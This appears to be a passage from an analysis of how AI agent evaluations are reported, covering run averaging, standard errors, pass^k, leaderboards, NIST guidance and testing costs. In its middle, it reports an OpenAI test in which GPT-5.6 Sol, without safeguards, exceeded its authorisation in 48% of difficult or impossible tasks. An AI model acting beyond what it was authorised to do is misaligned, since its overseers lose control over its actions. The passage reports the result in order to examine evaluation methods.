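Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives scores as averages of five runs unless otherwise stated. The card reports that Anthropic left 34 of 200 tasks out of ProgramBench, a benchmark for rebuilding software, because the original programs failed too many of the tests. Anthropic also dropped 16 of 1,251 legal tasks because their data was faulty, and says it identified them before testing.

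The card sometimes gives both a lenient and a strict score. On the legal tasks, Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the grading criteria on average but met every criterion in only 19.1% of runs. This strict score requires every part of a single run to be right, so it isn't the same as pass^k.

The card's standard errors are harder to interpret. They are 1.6 to 2 points on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 3.5 to 4.5 points on the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science. Anthropic attributes the larger errors to the science tasks, most of which a given model solves at least 80% or at most 20% of the time.

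But the smaller errors match the binomial formula, which treats every run as a separate task. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 55.8% of 990 runs on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the formula gives an error of √(0.558 × 0.442/990), or 1.6 points. For its 700 runs on the science tasks, the same formula gives 1.9 points, about half the error that Anthropic reports. The card therefore seems to use two different methods. If so, the errors for Terminal-Bench 4.0 are too small to support a claim about new tasks. Adding a sentence to the card on what each error covers would clarify this.

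OpenAI's launch page for its September model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model will go beyond what it is authorised to do when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. Readers need the number of cases to interpret that zero, because 300 cases without a failure would be much stronger evidence than 20. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The card also has separate sections for some unusual conditions, such as a broken search tool.

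Leaderboards differ in which result they present first. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* opens with a single score of 65 on an index that combines several benchmarks. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) describes AA-3D, which ranks models on 55 scene-building tasks.

| Results | Included | Missing from the headline results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's summary table | Number of runs, effort level | Intervals, pass^k |
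| Artificial Analysis' model summary | Effort level, use of substitute models, cost and time per task | Number of runs, intervals, pass^k |
| AA-3D | 95% intervals | Date of the test |
| Princeton's leaderboard | Separate scores for consistency, altered conditions and safety | Intervals, pass^k |

Research benchmarks do better on repeatability. CAR-bench and *FinancialAuditBench* both publish pass^k, and CAR-bench also scores its scenario classes separately.

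Princeton also sets a good example in handling mistakes. Its tracker lists the corrections mentioned earlier, so anyone who used the old figures can see why they changed. It also names the four readers who reported the error in the consistency formula.

Official guidance has so far concentrated on simpler tests. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover agent evaluations. For topics such as agent reliability, it refers readers to other work, including the study by Rabanser and colleagues and AI 800-2, a guide from the US standards agency NIST. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments on a draft of that guide until 31 March 2026. Researchers at Princeton University replied that the draft focused on capability and should treat reliability as a main objective.

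A related NIST report on statistical uncertainty, AI 800-3, recommends fitting models that estimate how hard each question is and how much of the variation comes from each source. NIST demonstrated this approach on 22 language models and three sets of questions. None of the sets tests agents, but the same approach could separate variation between tasks from variation between runs.

### Is a full report worth the cost?

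Repeated runs can be cheap or very expensive. Khanal and colleagues paid about a third of a cent per run in their trial, while Artificial Analysis paid $26.54 per task to test Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting. At that price, the airline's 1,200 runs would cost about $32,000 instead of $480. A tester who can't afford this can run fewer tasks and publish wider intervals. Most of the other entries in the sample report, such as versions, dates, exclusions and untested conditions, take almost no effort to write down.

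A more serious objection is that a page with dozens of numbers is hard to use. A busy manager may read only the first, and a salesperson can quote whichever looks best. Combining the numbers into one reliability score would shorten the page but hide the wrongful refunds. The report is better if it begins with the decision, the rate of serious failures and the weighted success rate, and puts the class results below them. A leaderboard can still rank agents by one number if it also publishes the class scores.

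Small teams can manage with much less. Anthropic points out that early changes to an agent often have large effects, which a small test can detect. A reasonable minimum is 20 ordinary tasks and 20 edge cases, with three runs of each. At the sample report's prices, those 120 runs would cost $48. The team could publish the results in a few sentences:

> We tested version 3.2 on 5 November, with three runs per task and no retries. It solved 17 of 20 ordinary tasks and 12 of 20 edge cases in all three runs. Two runs ended in a wrongful refund. We did not test phone calls or group bookings.

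A test this small can reveal a serious problem but can't rule one out. The margin of error for each group would be about ±17 points if the tasks varied as much as those in the earlier 87-task example. Even if all 20 edge cases were different forbidden requests and the agent refused every one, it might still wrongly grant up to 14% of such requests. The team should have a person approve refunds until it has tested the agent on many more cases.
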